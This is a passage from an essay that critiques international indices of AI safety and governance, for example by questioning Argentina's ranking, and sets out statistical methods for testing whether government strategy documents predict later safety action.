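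The laws in the index are mostly about cybersecurity, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats. South Korea's is a cybersecurity bill, although its parliament had passed the AI Basic Act about six weeks before the index came out. The index does not list the AI Act for any EU member. Canada's entry is Bill C-26, a cybersecurity bill that lapsed at the same prorogation as Bill C-27.

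The lists also contain small mistakes that a second coder would probably have noticed. The summary names New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand. The summary also leaves out Singapore, for which the appendix lists both.

The team marked government planning for existential risk as absent in all 40 countries. That may well be a fair finding about early 2025, but an indicator with the same value everywhere can't rank countries, and its correlation with any outcome is undefined. Differences in this pillar therefore come only from the company grades, which exist for the United States, Britain and China. Britain's grade is a D for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American. Scoring government plans by degree, for example by whether a government mentions loss of control, names a responsible body or funds any work on it,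 would probably have distinguished at least a few countries.

### Argentina's safety institution

Argentina ranks 13th, just above Italy and India, although the index lists no law, framework, signature or meeting for it. Its listed safety institution is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, its Spanish initials), for which Zeng and colleagues cite an Argentine government news page on new tools to fight cybercrime.

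The unit is part of the security ministry's cybercrime directorate, and the federal police and security forces send representatives to it. Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) created the unit to use AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its tasks include patrolling social networks and the dark web, running facial recognition on live camera footage, predicting crimes from past data and defusing explosives with robots. None involves testing AI models or preventing the harm they might cause, and the order involves no new spending. The cybercrime official in charge of the unit described it as a way to improve existing procedures, according to La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024).

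Within a month, Amnesty International's Argentine branch and six other organisations had asked the ministry for information about the unit (CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024)). If AI safety is defined broadly enough to include privacy, a unit like this is closer to a source of risk than a safeguard.

If the six pillars count equally and the unit earned Argentina full marks for institutions, the unit contributed 16.7 of the country's 27.9 points. Without it, Argentina would score 11.2 and come last. If the unit earned only half marks, removing it would still drop Argentina to about 35th. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) summarises OECD guidance that calls for checking how robust a composite index is, and removing one doubtful entry is one of the simplest checks.

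One entry matters so much because the scores below the top dozen are close together. The Netherlands, in 12th place, scores 40.2, and the 28 countries below it all score between 15.8 and 27.9. The top eight are exactly the countries, other than Argentina, that have a safety institution on the list. For most of the others, rank is not very informative. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* groups countries into tiers, which suits scores this close together better than a numbered ranking.

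### Two broader indices

The same researchers compile a wider index of AI governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators. Four of these ask whether a national strategy exists, has specific targets or actions, covers skills, and addresses ethical risks, and each answer scores 0 or 100. All 40 countries have a strategy, so the first question doesn't distinguish between them. If the government in the invented passage deleted the testing institute from its strategy, all four scores would stay the same, because the promise to train 10,000 specialists would still count as a target.

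WITSA (2026), an association of technology industry bodies, reports a similar result from its index of 105 economies. National strategies and data rules are among the capabilities on which economies are converging fastest and differ least.

In the AGILE ranking, the United States fell from first to second place with a score of 69.9, just behind China's 70.1. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which lowered the American score for legislation. The scoring rules in the same report still list the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100 points for comprehensive AI law, perhaps because nobody updated that passage. Repealing the order didn't end government control over advanced models, as the export controls of June 2026 later showed.

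AGILE scores also rise with income per head. High-income countries average 58 on governance instruments, the pillar that contains strategies and laws, compared with 38 for other countries. The researchers note exceptions in both directions and conclude that wealth helps governance but does not determine it.

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and is mostly about human rights, so it is closer to the broad sense of AI safety. Its second edition, from July 2026, distinguishes more clearly between having a policy and implementing it. The publisher's summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* (Global Center on AI Governance), reports evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was active, and in 45% in the Global South. Of 215 recent AI frameworks, 164 were not binding.

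The gap between policy and implementation varies by subject. In the 39 African countries, topics under ethics and sustainability had the widest policy coverage, but the researchers found implementation for only about 20% of the frameworks, compared with about 66% for labour and skills. A coder who counted a sentence on ethics and a sentence on training as equal signs of commitment would miss this difference. Some implementation may be invisible to outsiders, as in the audits of American plans, but there is no obvious reason why ethics programmes would be three times as hard to find as training programmes.

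The two indices with "safety" or "responsible" in their names produce very different rankings.

| | Global Index for AI Safety (2025) | Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 53.3 |
| China | 72.7 | 43.6 |
| South Korea | 70.3 | 47.7 |
| France | 54.5 | 70.3 |
| Norway | 22.8 | 74.7 |
| Ireland | 22.4 | 71.4 |

Norway ranks first of 135 countries in an index of responsible AI and 28th of 40 in an index of AI safety. The publisher's summary gives scores for 16 of the countries in the safety index, and across those 16 the two indices' scores have a correlation of about −0.57. That figure exaggerates the conflict because the summary lists only the leaders in each region, and a comparison of all 40 might find no clear relationship. Even so, a government could cite whichever index ranks it higher.

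### How far AI indices agree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five major indices of national AI capacity and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.47. Adding AGILE and the first edition of the responsible AI index lowered the average to 0.33. Oxford Insights' readiness index and the International Monetary Fund's preparedness index were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.93, while the responsible AI index had a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's measure of AI activity. Estonia ranked fifth on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise Media's.

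Much of this disagreement is reasonable, because a country can have excellent digital services and few AI companies. But even the indices' measures of innovation and research, a subject they share, had an average correlation of only 0.58. Levy Yeyati also notes that the indices differ in the countries they cover, the years of their data and their sources. An index of AI safety would face all of these problems, along with the dispute over what safety means.

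His appendix comes closest to testing whether government documents match government actions. The responsible AI index scored government frameworks, such as strategies and laws, separately from government actions, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74 across countries. This gives some support for inferring action from documents, but the same local researchers collected the evidence for both scores in each country, so a generous researcher could have raised both.

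Comparing scores from different teams gives less reason for confidence. AGILE's score for governance instruments and the responsible AI index's score for government frameworks both reflect the rules and plans a government has adopted, yet their correlation is only 0.27. One team's scores for different things correlate more strongly than that, so the scores may depend more on the team than on the country. AGILE covers fewer countries, which may explain part of the difference, and Levy Yeyati cautions against comparing correlations across different samples.

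Rankings can also change what governments write. Several Latin American countries have published AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford's, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. Levy Yeyati calls the evidence anecdotal, but the incentive is clear. If a ranking rewarded safety language, ministries could add a safety chapter for no more than a consultant's fee, which would weaken the link between what strategies say and what governments do.

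### Designing a test against outcomes

No published study appears to have tested AI safety scores coded from government strategies against what those governments later did. In such a test, one team would code the strategies, and a second team that had not read them would score the same governments' actions two or three years later, such as the staff and budget of their safety institutes and their binding rules on severe harm. Using separate teams prevents knowledge of a government's actions from affecting how coders read its strategy.

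The outcome also has to concern safety. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes indicators such as patents, numbers of researchers, postgraduate programmes and investment. These are reasonable measures of growth in a country's AI sector, so a safety score that predicted them would probably be measuring ambition in AI rather than commitment to safety.

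Errors in either set of numbers will make the relationship look weaker than it is. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

where *r* is the correlation, *x* the text score and *y* the outcome score. Reliability here means the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between countries. If it is 0.6 for the text score, the other 40% of the variation is error. Random errors in the two scores have nothing to do with each other, so they add variation to each without adding anything to what the scores have in common.

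If the true correlation between safety language and safety action is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the text measure and 0.8 for the outcome measure, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.48, or 0.42. Even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only 0.69. A researcher who found 0.42 might wrongly conclude that safety language is a poor predictor of what governments do.

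The reliability in this formula is that of the country scores, not the coders' kappa, since some sentence-level errors cancel out in a country's score. A researcher can estimate it by having two separate teams score all the strategies and correlating the results. The formula also fails when the two scores share errors, as can happen when coders know a government's record, because shared errors raise the observed correlation.

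Filling gaps in the data can create the same problem. When an AGILE indicator has no data for a country in the current year or the year before, Zeng and colleagues fill it in using that country's other scores. The filled-in scores will agree with the others because they are derived from them, so an outside researcher who estimated reliability from that agreement would overestimate it.

### Too few countries

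Chance can shift a correlation a lot in samples this small. A correlation of 0.5 among 40 countries has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.70, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. With 12 countries, the same correlation has an interval of −0.10 to 0.83, so there may be no relationship at all.

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which converts *r* into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

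z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of *r* = 0.5 across 12 countries, Fisher's *z* is 0.549, with a standard error of 1/√9, or 0.33. The 95% confidence interval for *z* is 0.549 ± 0.653, which corresponds to correlations from −0.10 to 0.83.

Twelve is a realistic number of countries for a test that uses institute budgets as the outcome. In early 2025, Zeng and colleagues could list a safety institution for only nine of their 40 countries, including Argentina. A study of institute budgets would therefore have a handful of positive values and zeros for the rest, and the United States and Britain alone could determine the result. Adding more countries without an institute would enlarge the sample but add little information about how much governments spend once they set one up.

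By the same arithmetic, a researcher needs about 42 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.42. More than 80 governments have strategies, so a study of that size is feasible, but 42 countries are enough only if nothing else explains the relationship.

### Wealth as a rival explanation

Rich countries can afford both long strategies and testing institutes. A researcher can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how far text and action are related among countries of similar income:

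partial r = (r_ta − r_tw × r_aw) / √((1 − r_tw²)(1 − r_aw²))

Here *t*, *a* and *w* stand for text, action and wealth, so r_ta is the correlation between text and action. Suppose r_ta is 0.5, and text and action each have a correlation of 0.6 with income per head. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.22. Controlling for wealth removes more than half of the apparent relationship, and with 40 countries the 95% interval for the partial correlation is about −0.10 to 0.50. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.22 reliably would take about 160 countries, nearly twice as many as have a strategy.

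The correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to 36% of the variation, is invented but plausible. In regressions by Levy Yeyati, income per head and an indicator for Latin America together accounted for 18% to 43% of the variation in six of the seven indices, and 3% in Stanford's.

Adjusting for wealth makes sense in a study of commitment, because a poor government that spends a large share of a small budget on safety may be more committed than a rich one that spends more. In a study of outcomes alone, the adjustment would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, since money is how a government acts on its commitments. Income is also only one rival explanation. A country with a leading AI developer, such as the United States, Britain or China, has more to regulate and more experts to hire. But each extra adjustment makes the estimates less precise, and a sample of 40 gives little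 precision to begin with.

### Following the same country over time

A better design compares each government with itself. If Norway is richer than Peru in both 2023 and 2027, that difference can't explain why one of them started writing more about safety in between. The researcher would code two editions of each strategy, record safety action two years after each, and test whether

change in action = b × change in text + change common to all countries + error

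has a *b* clearly above zero. The common change allows for events, such as a famous accident, that move words and spending everywhere at once. A useful extra check is to run the test backwards. If changes in text predict action that took place before the new edition, officials are describing what they have already done.

However, subtracting two noisy scores leaves mostly noise. The reliability of a change is roughly (reliability − correlation between editions) / (1 − correlation between editions). If the text scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the two editions have a correlation of 0.4, the change has a reliability of only 0.33. If similar arithmetic gives 0.5 for changes in action, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two changes would appear as about 0.24, and detecting it would take about 130 countries.

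Better coding helps more here than anywhere else. Raising the reliability of the text score from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the reliability of the change to about 0.75 and cut the number of countries needed to about 56. Several coders should read each edition, with old and new editions in random order so that shifts in the coders' strictness don't look like changes between editions. Fewer than 56 governments may have published two strategies so far, so a researcher might have to add other regular documents, such as ministers' annual statements on technology.

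Existing indices are poor substitutes for this work because their compilers keep changing them. Zeng and colleagues went from 14 countries and 39 indicators to 40 countries and 43 indicators in one edition. They also score many indicators by a country's distance from the average, so a government that changes nothing can lose points when others change. The OECD doesn't intend its own AI index as a ranking, and warns that year-to-year differences need careful interpretation because the indicators and data may change. The responsible AI index is more promising because it now records frameworks and implementation separately for 135 countries. If the next edition uses the same questions, researchers could check whether governments that added policies between editions also implemented more of them.
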